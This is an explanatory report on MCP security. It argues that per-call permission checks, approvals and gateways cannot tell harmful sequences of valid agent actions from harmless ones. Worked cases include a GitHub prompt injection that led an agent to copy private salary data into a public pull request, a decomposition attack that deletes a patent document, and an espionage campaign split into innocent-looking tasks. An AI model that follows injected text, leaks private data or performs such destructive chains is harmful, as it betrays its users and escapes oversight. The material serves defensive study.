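# Can the Model Context Protocol and Conventional Security Tools Detect Harmful Sequences of Valid Agent Actions?

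## What is the Model Context Protocol, and what watches an agent that uses it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications find and call external tools and data sources. Its main users are AI agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or posting a comment, receives the result, and picks the next action. These actions can combine to cause a breach even if the user has allowed each one. Whether anyone can detect the breach depends on which software records which actions, and that depends on how MCP divides the work.

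Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released MCP as open source in November 2024. Its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), explains that every new data source needed its own custom connector. ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, a Japanese trade-press article, shows how a shared standard reduces this work. Connecting n models to m services one by one takes up to n × m connectors, while a shared standard brings the number down towards n + m. For ten models and twenty services, that means about 30 connectors instead of up to 200.

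In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), count more than 2,500 contributors in *Two Years of MCP Builders*. Anthropic put downloads of MCP's development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, at more than 700 million a month in November 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so the figure better indicates how much software depends on MCP than how many people use it. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, plan two releases a year.

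### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools. A client is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server. For example, Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when it then connects to a server for local files (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

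An MCP server can run locally or remotely. The file server in that example runs on the user's own computer, where the host starts it as a process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Sentry's server runs on Sentry's machines, and the client reaches it over HTTP.

Each client is paired with only one server, partly for security. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history, handles the user's consent and enforces policy. The Sentry server therefore receives the agent's calls to Sentry but has no record of the file that the agent opened a minute earlier through another server, unless the model copies some of that file into an argument.

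### One request, there and back

Suppose a user asks an agent about the weather in Chicago, and the host is connected to a weather server. The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. For each of its tools, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool is named `get_weather` and requires one argument, a location.

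The host collects such lists from all its servers and merges them into a single registry for the model. The model now has the user's question and a menu of tools. It produces a request for `get_weather`; the host intercepts that request and routes it to the right client, which sends the server this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
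    "arguments": { "location": "Chicago" }
  }
}
```

The server does whatever it needs to do to find the weather, and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Temperature: 72°F, partly cloudy" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds the returned text to the conversation, and the model either answers the user or requests another tool call. (The example omits the `_meta` field, which carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a real request.) The `id` matches the reply to its request. Neither message contains the user's question or refers to an earlier call.

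### Who decides on the next call

The model chooses the next tool call each time a result comes back. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own based on the context and the user's prompts. In a conventional program, a developer writes the order of the calls into the code, where a reviewer can read it. A reviewer can't read an agent's order of calls in advance because it is only determined during the run. Failed calls can also affect what the model does next. For example, if a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, the server returns the error as text so that the model can correct the date and try again.

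The model also carries data from one call to the next. In an example from Model Context Protocol, a shop's server has one tool that creates a basket and another that adds an item to it. The first call returns a basket number, which the model has to supply as an argument to the second. MCP does not link the two calls; it transmits a string in a result and, later, the same string in an argument. Here both calls go to one server, which can match the numbers. If the model passed a string from one company's server to another's, only the conversation in the host would reliably contain both the result and the argument.

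The host's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions written by server authors and the tools' responses all reach the model as text in one context. A response may contain a web page or a bug report that a stranger posted. Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it by letting programs send a query separately from its values, so that the database never runs a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Hosts label text that came from tools, and developers train models to give it less authority than the user's words, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

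Prompt injection exploits that failure. It places text in data the agent reads, and the agent follows that text as if it were an instruction from its user. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual places for such text: a file, a web page, a document collection that the agent searches, or a memory file that it reads again in a later session. A tool description can also contain injected text, and a server can change its descriptions after the user has connected to it. The specification requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional hints about how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. Distrusting the description is harder because the model needs it to choose a tool.

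### Actions that never pass through MCP

Agents rarely depend on MCP alone. As King and colleagues note, agent software in production also has built-in tools, such as a command shell, file readers and writers, web fetchers, searchable document indexes and memory files. The host runs these itself, without a `tools/call` message. A coding agent might read a bug report through an MCP server, open a source file with its built-in reader, run the tests in its shell and then post a proposed change through MCP. The MCP traffic would contain only the first and last steps.

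A message also doesn't show what a server did to produce its answer. A local server is a program with its own access to the computer, so it could read an unrelated file and still send the same weather reply as above.

For these reasons, the useful unit for security work is the session, meaning all the actions an agent takes on one task, across every server and built-in tool. MCP used "session" more narrowly, for a link between a client and a single server, and the Model Context Protocol changelog for July 2026 records the removal of these protocol sessions. An open connection cannot serve as the unit instead because a client may send unrelated requests over it, according to the Model Context Protocol draft specification. Researchers can set the session's boundary themselves, as King and colleagues did by running each session in a fresh container, an isolated environment on a computer, and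 counting everything from the container's start to its teardown. An agent inside a desktop application has no such clear boundary, and they leave that case to future work.

### What the existing controls observe

The most direct check on a tool call is a permission check. When a user connects an agent to a remote server, the client typically receives an access token, a string it sends with each request to prove what the user has granted. A scope is a named permission attached to that token, such as permission to read files. The server compares the token with the request, and it may leave out of `tools/list` any tool that the scopes do not cover. The host can add its own check by asking the user to approve the call. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the client show the call's inputs before sending them. The server's check and the host's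 check are both per-call checks, meaning that they decide on one tool call without using the calls before it. The user may remember the earlier calls, but the approval prompt only has to show the current one.

Organisations can also place a gateway between clients and remote servers to inspect a call's metadata (its tool name, time and size) or its content (the text of its arguments and response). The specification uses "metadata" more loosely, to include tool descriptions. Since July 2026, the tool's name has been sent in an HTTP header, while the arguments stay in the request body. In the sample request in the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), a gateway can read the tool name, `search`, from the headers, but it must read the body to show that the agent searched for otters. Server developers can copy selected arguments into headers, such as the region for a database query,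 though the specification advises against copying passwords or personal data.

Logs record calls for someone to examine later. A server's operator can log the calls to that server, and a gateway can log what passes through it. The host can record much more: the user's request, the model's messages, and the calls to every server and built-in tool. The specification recommends that clients log tool usage for audit but does not require it, so each product's developer decides how much to keep. MCP's own Logging feature, which the July 2026 revision deprecated, was a channel for servers' debugging and monitoring messages, not an audit log of the agent's calls.

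Endpoint detection software runs on a computer and watches its processes, files and network connections for signs of attack. It works below the level of the agent, so it can record a process opening a file whether that process belongs to an MCP server or to the agent's shell, without relying on the agent's own account of what happened. The resulting data looks very different from a list of tool calls. King and colleagues used strace, a Linux diagnostic tool rather than a commercial endpoint product, to trace system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system. They recorded about 3,500 events in an average session. Such a trace contains file paths and network addresses, while the user's request and the model's messages are in the application's records.

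Static analysis examines code, configuration or tool descriptions without running them. An analyst can read a server's source code before installing it, check the host's configuration to see which servers the host will start and which credentials it will pass to them, and inspect the tool descriptions that `tools/list` returns. The analyst can do all of this before there is a session to observe.

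Two other kinds of control take more than one action into account. A session monitor is a detector that judges many or all of a session's actions together. It can use the host's transcript, endpoint events or both, but it has no information beyond the records it receives. A flow rule is a fixed rule about where data may go or which action may follow another, and the host or another component enforces it during the session.

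| Observer | What it sees | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope check at a server | The access token and one request to that server | Before the tool runs |
| Confirmation prompt in the host | One proposed call, with its arguments if the host displays them | Before the client sends the call |
| Gateway | Metadata of calls to remote servers; content as well if it opens the body | Before it forwards the call |
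| Server log | Calls to that one server, in whatever detail the operator keeps | Records during the session; review usually comes later |
| Host log | Potentially the user's request, the model's messages, and all MCP and built-in tool calls | Records during the session; review usually comes later |
| Endpoint detection | Processes, files and network connections on one computer | During the session, or afterwards from stored events |
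| Static analysis | Code, configuration and tool descriptions | Before the agent runs |
| Session monitor | Many or all of a session's actions, from the host, the endpoint or both | During the session or after it |
| Flow rule | Where data came from, or which actions came before, and the action proposed next | During the session, before the action runs |

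## Can steps that each look valid add up to a compromise?

An agent can leak private data or destroy a document in three steps that each look ordinary. Two examples show how, and later sections return to both.

### A leak on GitHub and a lost document

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test by that security company in which an agent could reach a user's public and private repositories through GitHub's MCP server. The agent was the Claude Desktop application running the model Claude 4 Opus. The researchers had posted an issue containing a prompt injection on the public repository, and the user asked the agent to look at the open issues there. The agent then took these steps:

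1. It read the issue in the public repository.
2. It read data from the user's private repositories.
3. It opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in the public repository and put the private data in it.

Anyone could then read about the user's private repositories, salary and plan to move to South America. This was a proof of concept that Invariant Labs ran on demonstration repositories.

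GitHub's server worked as its developers intended. The agent could reach the private data because the server uses the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. That account has permission to read issues, read private files and open pull requests, and a programmer could reasonably ask an agent to do any of these. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

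In the other example, nothing leaves the user's storage. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, describe an attacker who has access to a user's agent and gives it three housekeeping requests. The agent carries them out:

1. It compresses an important document, a patent application, into a ZIP archive.
2. It deletes the original, because the archive now holds a copy.
3. It deletes all ZIP archives to free disk space.

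The third step destroys the last copy. People routinely compress files, remove duplicates and clear out old archives, and any account with permission to delete files may do so.

### Why a per-call check cannot separate good sequences from bad ones

A per-call check takes the caller, the tool and the arguments as inputs and returns "allow" or "block". The same inputs always give the same answer. The call's place in the session is not one of the inputs, so if the check allows a set of calls in one order, it allows them in every order.

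If the last step in the document example comes first, the agent deletes all ZIP archives, then compresses the patent application and deletes the original. The three calls and their arguments are the same, but the document survives inside the new archive. A per-call check has to allow both sessions or interrupt both. An administrator could forbid bulk deletion, which would save the document in the harmful session but also prevent the harmless clean-up.

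In the GitHub example, the agent can't put private text into a pull request before reading it, so changing the order of the calls would also change their arguments. A fairer comparison is between two sessions that end in the same call. In one, a user dictates a sentence about moving to South America and asks the agent to add it to a project's public page, so the agent opens a pull request with that sentence. In the other, the agent copies the same sentence from a private file into a pull request. GitHub's server receives an identical request from the same account both times, so the leak can only be identified from the earlier calls.

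This argument covers only checks that are limited to those three inputs. A file server could stop the third step by refusing to delete an archive that holds the only copy of a document, but it would have to examine what is on the disk, which depends on the earlier calls. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, which also compares a call with the ones before it.

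A check on arguments can also catch a leak without any history of the agent's actions if the leaked data is recognisable. Access keys often have a fixed format, so a filter can find one in a pull request, but a salary or a plan to move abroad has no such format. Invariant Labs says that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss its attack, though the company offers its own security tools and gives no figures for those detectors.

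Tests of existing tools are consistent with this argument. AgentSpec compares individual tool calls with hand-written rules. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AgentSpec does not flag attacks made up of permissible steps, because each call can satisfy its rule. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) reviews three recent defences for MCP and finds that their developers had not evaluated any of them on multi-step chains.

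Guard models, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe, are more flexible than hand-written rules, but they have the same difficulty when they receive only one step at a time. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, created 253 harmful tasks for agents and had a language model split them into subtasks, six per task on average. They gave three guard models each subtask on its own, without the overall task or the neighbouring subtasks. The guard models labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks benign. The researchers designed the tasks to split this way, so the results confirm that harmless-looking steps can serve a harmful goal, but they don't show how often real attackers can split a task this cleanly.

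### When even a full record leaves doubt

The obvious remedy is to look at the whole session, which helps a great deal in establishing what happened, but less in identifying who wanted it to happen.

In the GitHub test, the host's log would contain the user's request, the text of the issue and all the calls. An analyst could see that the user had asked only about open issues and had never mentioned the private repositories. But if the user had told the agent to do whatever the issues asked, either that request or the issue's text could have led to the pull request, and the log would not show which one did. The model's messages may include an explanation, but it could be wrong.

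The document example is harder still, because the log would record the same three requests from the user's account whether the owner had been careless or a stranger had taken over the account.

### A malicious user, an injected instruction or a mistake

A harmful sequence can start in three ways, and the same calls can result from each of them.

A malicious user gives the agent harmful work directly. The user might be an outsider with a stolen account, an employee, or a paying customer who wants to attack somebody else. Researchers call it a decomposition attack when the user divides the work into innocent-looking parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines this as splitting a harmful aim into requests that can achieve it together but not individually. The document example is a decomposition attack.

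With prompt injection, the user is the victim and has asked only for something harmless, as in the GitHub example.

An agent can also cause the damage by mistake, without an attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent compresses a large document, deletes the original, and an hour later deletes all ZIP archives because they look like old downloads. Li and colleagues built their test around ten known ways agents fail, several of which need no attacker. For example, an agent may act before gathering the necessary information, ignore a constraint it knows about, or trust a tool's result without checking it.

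The origin of a harmful sequence matters because many defences address only one origin. Some systems separate the user's instructions from the text that tools return, and give that text no authority. This can stop an injected instruction, but Li and colleagues point out that it does not address their attacks, which arrive through the trusted user's channel. Training a model to refuse people with bad intentions doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A check on the outcome, such as whether a deletion would remove the last copy of a file, could help in all three cases because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

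### How often agents carry out a harmful sequence

Li and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs and UC Berkeley first posted STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) in September 2025 and have since revised it. The paper provides the most detailed measurement of how often an agent will complete a harmful sequence for a malicious user.

The researchers produced 483 cases in 66 simulated environments. Four of them, which cover banking, travel, office work and spam filtering, account for 390 cases. Each case is a chain of two to six tool calls, and every call except the last has to look harmless. Of the 483 chains, 409 have only two or three calls. The researchers' software ran each chain in its environment to check that the calls worked. A language model then played the attacker and had up to three attempts to get the agent to make the final call. Another model judged whether the agent had fully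 achieved the harmful goal.

Across eight agents, the attacker succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first attempt and in 91.2% by the third. By then, the success rate was between 91.3% and 95.0% for seven of the agents and 77.8% for the other, Mistral's Magistral-Small. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the model's limited ability, since it rarely refused. No agent refused in more than 3.5% of cases on any attempt.

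They also tried to protect the agents by adding text to their standing instructions. The results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, were as follows:

| Defence | Attack success after first attempt | After third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's words so that the agent can tell them from its standing instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| List ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
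| Summarise the user's intent over the whole conversation | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms against benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Add safety guidelines learned from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits clearly helped at first, but most of the effect had disappeared by the third attempt. ToolShield held up better, but it had an advantage because the researchers had derived its guidelines from 124 attack runs in the four main environments. On three other models, the attacker succeeded within three attempts 74.3% to 92.5% of the time against the four defences without such guidelines. Oddly, the attacker's three-attempt success rate on GPT-4.1 fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when the researchers gave it the exact text of the defence, partly because the agent refused more often.

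Two of the defences ask the agent to consider the entire conversation, and Li and colleagues suggest they can stand in for monitors that read the full history. They are imperfect substitutes, because the agent has to judge its own next action while the attacker is talking to it, whereas a separate monitor could read the calls without taking part in the conversation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test monitors that use audit logs, patterns of actions or changes in the environment. Their results are therefore poor evidence that session monitors would fail.

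### What the 91.2% figure does and doesn't mean

The 91.2% figure is for an attacker who could write to the agent as its user and knew its tools, the available data and the starting state of the environment. It does not measure an outsider's chance of compromising a working agent. An employee or someone with a stolen account might have much of this information, but a stranger who posts an issue on GitHub usually would not. The study also did not test prompt injection.

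The agents also didn't carry out the early steps themselves. Each received a synthetic conversation history in which those steps had already happened, and the test began when the attacker asked for the last one. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could sometimes fabricate such a history, for instance in software that accepts earlier messages as input. Even so, the test gave no credit to agents that would have refused the first step.

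More surprisingly, much of the attack's success did not depend on the chain. On the 390 cases from the four main environments, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time. When the researchers removed the history and had the attacker pursue the same final goal in a single message, the attack still succeeded 72.8% of the time. The earlier steps therefore added about 22 percentage points, which is substantial. But these agents would do many harmful things without the earlier steps, and in those cases a good check on the final call might have been enough.

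The study also has more routine problems. The same model, GPT-4.1, designed the chains, played the attacker and judged the results. The researchers ran each test once and reported no confidence intervals, so small differences between defences may be noise. They kept only chains that had worked in the environment, so the success rate leaves out attack plans that proved impossible.

Li and colleagues' own test on MCP shows how much an attacker's success depends on the test conditions. They connected GPT-4.1 to a real file server and a real browser-automation server. This time the attacker knew only the task and the tool descriptions, and had to discover through tool calls which files and data existed. With chains that the researchers' software had prepared and tested in advance, the attacker succeeded in 35.5% of 139 scenarios. Without prepared chains, it succeeded in four of 32 tasks (12.5%).

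Those two percentages are less comparable than they look. The 32 tasks overlap with the 139 scenarios but are far fewer, and on a wider set of 356 tasks, the attacker without prepared chains succeeded 21.1% of the time. The results also depend on the scoring, as a second classifier counted 52.9% of the 139 scenarios as complete. Li and colleagues attribute the drop from 95.1% to 35.5% mainly to the attacker's lack of knowledge. But the tasks were also different, and real servers had permission limits, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each factor contributed. Still, 35.5% is a better starting point than 91.2% for assessing an attacker with limited knowledge of an MCP system.

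### Do newer models resist?

All eight agents in the STAC study ran on models from 2025 or earlier. *HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the STAC cases with newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. It tested a method that automatically revises the software around a model after reading brief descriptions or a few examples of a new attack. The method outperformed existing defences on STAC and on Agent-SafetyBench, a broader collection of tests for unsafe behaviour. On Agent-SafetyBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved unsafely in 45.4% of cases without a defence and GPT-5.4-mini in 38.9%. With the new method and a few examples, these rates fell to 21.2% and 20.2%. Agent-SafetyBench includes many failures that involve no harmful sequence, so these rates can't replace the STAC figure, but they show that newer models still make many unsafe calls.

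Kothamasu and colleagues' test is closer to the question. They found that state-of-the-art agents refused complete harmful tasks at high rates, but refused the same tasks much less often once they were split into subtasks. Better refusal of openly harmful requests therefore doesn't carry over to requests that look harmless. However, the subtasks did not have to be given in the same conversation. An agent that receives only one of them has no sequence to recognise, so its failure to refuse is unsurprising.

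The latest models also differ in how well they resist manipulation. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tested personal assistants against social engineering, in which an attacker tries to manipulate the assistant over many rounds of conversation. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, the success rate was 11.7% against Claude Opus 5, 14.3% against Kimi K3 and 34.8% against GLM 5.3 Flash. The test didn't cover tool chains, so Claude Opus 5 wouldn't necessarily do as well on STAC. A survey, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), found reported success rates from 24% to 98% for prompt injection and attacks on agents' memory, and warns against merging them into one number. The tests differ in their agents, their attacks and whether any defence was active.

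A more cautious model lowers the risk by completing fewer harmful sequences. But the per-call check still has the same weakness, because it returns the same result for the same call whichever model made it.

### An espionage campaign in small tasks

Attackers have used this approach outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

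The group's software split each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, testing credentials and extracting data. It passed these tasks to instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used tools through MCP servers. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The company estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation.

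In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude extracted password hashes from a database and created a hidden account for later access. These are not everyday office tasks, but they could pass as legitimate because the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences, and real testers do similar things with the owner's permission. A tool call contains no proof of that permission. The GitHub and document examples are better evidence that ordinary actions can combine to cause harm.

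The campaign also shows that safeguards in the host depend on who controls it. The attackers ran the agent, so they could choose its MCP servers, approve its calls and ignore its logs. Confirmation prompts and host policies protect a user whose agent goes wrong, but they don't stop a user who is the attacker. That left detection to Anthropic, which could observe the use of its model, and to the targeted organisations, which could monitor their own systems.

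Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but only after the group had launched its campaign. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second. The detection is encouraging for monitoring that looks beyond single requests, but the account rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and the report includes no logs for outsiders to examine.

### How many attacks have several stages?

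Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, looked at a larger set of cases. "Promptware" is their name for prompts that act like malware, and a kill chain is a security model that divides an attack into stages. Theirs has seven:

1. Initial access, when the malicious text reaches the model.
2. Privilege escalation, when it gets the model past its safety limits.
3. Reconnaissance, when it finds out what data and tools are available.
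4. Persistence, when it remains in stored data or memory for later use.
5. Command and control, when the attacker sends new instructions remotely.
6. Lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
7. Actions on the objective, such as stealing data or money.

The researchers analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and found that at least 21 crossed four or more stages. The paper's introduction gives the number as fifteen, but its table of cases supports the higher count. The three cases from 2023 had two or three stages, while several from 2025 and 2026 had five.

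Multi-stage attacks are therefore hard to dismiss as a curiosity. But the 58% figure for attacks with four stages can't be generalised to all attacks on agents, because the researchers chose prominent cases, many of which were demonstrations by security researchers. The trend over time may partly reflect demonstrations becoming more ambitious. One tool call can also cover several stages, and a stage such as privilege escalation may involve text that a good filter would recognise as malicious. The count therefore supports the claim that attacks unfold over time, but not that every step looks valid.

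Persistence is a particular problem for session monitoring because it lets text injected in one session affect the agent in another. It appears in 17 of the 36 cases in Brodt and colleagues' table. The espionage group also combined results from multiple sessions. In these cases, even a complete record of one session could lack the step that explains the harm.

A malicious user can create the same gap deliberately. In an experiment in *Magnet* (2026), an expert divided a harmful objective into subtasks, and the researchers gave each one to a new agent with no memory of the others. They could see the pattern only when they considered the results together. The steps can also be spread across agents that exchange messages, so *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends monitoring the agents' joint activity. To connect such steps, a defender needs records that identify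 the same user, data or task across sessions and agents.

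## What can permission scopes in MCP prevent?

An administrator who withholds a permission that one step needs can stop a harmful sequence without recognising it as an attack. The GitHub leak would have failed if the agent had been unable to read private repositories. But users often need the same permissions for ordinary work, and MCP's system for granting them doesn't cover every server.

### How a client gets permission

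The July 2026 specification makes this system optional. Developers who use it for a server that clients reach over HTTP should follow the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*. These build on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without giving it the password. The process has four main steps:

1. The client sends a request without an access token. The server refuses it and points the client to an authorization server, which issues tokens.
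2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, where the user agrees to the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token to the client.
4. The client attaches the token to each request it sends to the MCP server.

When the client asks for a token, it must name the MCP server it wants to use. That server must reject any token issued for a different one, so someone who steals a token for a calendar server can't use it on a payroll server. An MCP server also must not forward the client's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the other service's logs could then show the requests as coming from the wrong program.

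The July revision also added protection for tokens. A client may use many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one could trick the client into sending that server a login code issued by an honest server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must now check the issuer's name, if the response includes it, before exchanging the code for a token. The client also may not reuse its credentials with a different authorization server. These changes are useful, but they would not have affected the GitHub leak, because the agent used the user's genuine token at the right server.

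### Local servers are outside the system

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, local servers that communicate over standard input and output should not use this process. They should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings that a program receives when it starts. The previous revision, from November 2025, contains the same instruction.

GitHub's server can run this way. Following GitHub's setup instructions, the user creates a personal access token, stores it in an environment variable and has the host pass it to the server. The user chooses the token's permissions on GitHub's website, not through MCP.

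A local file server may not need a token. It runs under the user's account, so it can normally open any file the user can open. If the agent in the document example used such a server, there would be no MCP scope to withhold. An administrator would have to restrict the server's process instead, for example by running it in a container with access to only one folder.

### Scopes, and requests for more

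When a server first refuses a client, it can name the scopes the client needs, such as `files:read`. The client should then request only those. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The specification's reasoning is that a general-purpose client can't tell which scopes a task requires, so the user should decide.

This fallback can produce very broad grants. If a developer publishes every possible scope and names none in the refusal, each new client will ask for all of them. Security Best Practices lists publishing every scope as a common mistake. This practice makes a stolen token more dangerous, and users may abandon the process when they see a long list of permissions.

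The recommended alternative is to start with a few low-risk scopes and add more when the agent needs them. Suppose an agent with `files:read` tries to save a file. The server refuses the call with the error `insufficient_scope` and lists `files:write` as the required scope. The client requests a new token and, if the authorization server grants it, retries the call. This gives the user a chance to refuse before the agent gets write access.

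However, permissions accumulate. The client requests its earlier scopes together with the new one, so the new token covers both `files:read` and `files:write`. The specification is designed this way so that the agent keeps the access it needs for other operations. As a result, a long session can end with a much broader token than it started with.

A server can also base the required scope on a call's arguments. For example, a developer could require one scope for writing to private repositories and another for writing to public ones. This makes the check more precise, but the server still checks each call separately. According to Model Context Protocol, a server may not change its tool list as a side effect of other requests on the connection. GitHub therefore couldn't remove the pull-request tool from the list in response to the agent reading a private file. It could still refuse the call,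 which would be a flow rule.

### The permissions behind the GitHub leak

GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token. A classic token has broad scopes, the most important of which is `repo`, which GitHub's documentation describes as full access to public and private repositories. The narrower `public_repo` scope covers only public ones. A fine-grained token has separate permissions for different kinds of content, and the user can limit it to selected repositories.

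The steps in the leak need these permissions:

| Step | Classic token | Fine-grained token | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an issue in a public repository | No scope | Public read access, which every token has | Summarising bug reports |
| Read a file in a private repository | `repo` | Contents: read | Answering a question about the code |
| Put text in a public pull request | `public_repo` or `repo` | Contents: write, and Pull requests: write | Proposing a bug fix |

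A programmer could need all of these in one afternoon. With a classic token, the `repo` scope alone allows the whole leak. The server's setup instructions advise users to grant only necessary permissions, but they list `repo` first.

The first step needs no special permission because anyone can read a public issue. Reducing the token's scopes therefore can't keep a stranger's text away from the agent.

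GitHub's server handles missing permissions differently depending on how the user authenticates. With a classic token, it hides the tools that the token's scopes don't cover. *PAT Scope Filtering* presents this as a way to reduce clutter and errors. With a fine-grained token, the server shows all tools, and GitHub refuses any call that the token doesn't permit. With OAuth, the remote server asks the user for more scopes when a call needs them (GitHub, 2026). An injected instruction to open a pull request could then lead to a permission request, which a user who expects the agent to fix a bug might well accept.

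### What a narrower grant costs

A user could have prevented the leak with any of these grants:

| Grant | Step that fails | Ordinary work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write access to the public repository only | Reading the private files | Using private code or notes to fix a public bug |
| Read-only access to all repositories | Opening the pull request | Proposing changes and replying to issues |
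| Write access to private repositories, read-only access to public ones | Opening the public pull request | Contributing fixes to the public project |

The refusal comes from GitHub, so it holds even if the injected text has completely misled the model. This is the main advantage of scopes over training a model to resist manipulation.

The first grant would have caused little inconvenience in Invariant Labs' test, since the user asked only about the public repository. It is more inconvenient for someone who moves between public and private projects all day and has to change tokens for each task. Invariant Labs calls token permissions rigid and prefers rules enforced during the session, such as its one-repository limit. It sells software that enforces such rules, but the table supports its point about lost work.

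GitHub's server also has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users enable, according to a post on tool labels by Model Context Protocol (2026). The rest may need the agent to have write access, or they may never have looked at the setting.

Read-only access to GitHub also doesn't stop a leak through another tool. Once the agent has read the private files, their text is in the conversation. If the agent can send email or use a command shell with internet access, it can pass the text on without writing anything to GitHub.

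Another option is to keep strangers' text away from the agent. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced Lockdown mode, which hides content in public repositories unless its author has permission to push changes there. This could have blocked the malicious issue in the test, but it would also block ordinary bug reports from strangers, which are a major reason to have a public issue list. The same release added a filter for invisible characters and hidden markup, which would not have helped here because the instructions were in readable text.

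No narrower grant of this kind would be useful in the document example, because the agent needs permission to delete files to free disk space for the user. Withholding that permission would protect the patent application but prevent the agent from doing the job.

### Two servers, two tokens

Suppose an agent reads a confidential contract through a document server and emails its text to an outsider through a mail server. The document server receives a request to read a file, and the mail server receives a request to send a message, each with a different token. Each server checks its own token, which permits the request.

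The operator of the document server can't tell where the text went, and the operator of the mail server can't tell where it came from. This separation prevents the document server from using the mail token to send messages itself. But each token describes only what the agent may do at one server, so no scope on either token represents the ability to read a contract and then email it.

A shared authorization server would not solve the problem either. It could have issued both tokens and recorded that the agent held both permissions, but it would not receive the tool calls, which go to the MCP servers. Its record would therefore be the same whether the agent had emailed the contract or a lunch invitation. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that a typical deployment is more complex than an arrangement between one user and one application. The remaining candidate is the host,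 which the Model Context Protocol makes responsible for controlling interactions between servers.

### What user approval adds

A user who approves calls in the host can notice combinations of calls that neither server can detect. Since July 2026, a server can also respond to a call by requesting more information, which the client gets from the user before trying again. In the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase gives two uses: confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data. However, the server can base its request only on the information it has, which doesn't include calls to other servers.

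The user could have stopped the GitHub leak by checking requests carefully before approving them, as DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out. The user had asked about issues in a public repository, so a request to read a private one should have looked odd. The proposed pull request also contained the user's salary, which they could have noticed if the host displayed the full text.

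The harm is harder for the user to spot in the document example. At the last prompt, the user would decide whether the agent may delete all ZIP archives. To see a reason to refuse, the user would have to remember that one archive holds the only copy of the patent application, perhaps an hour after approving the deletion of the original. If the user is the attacker, approval offers no protection.

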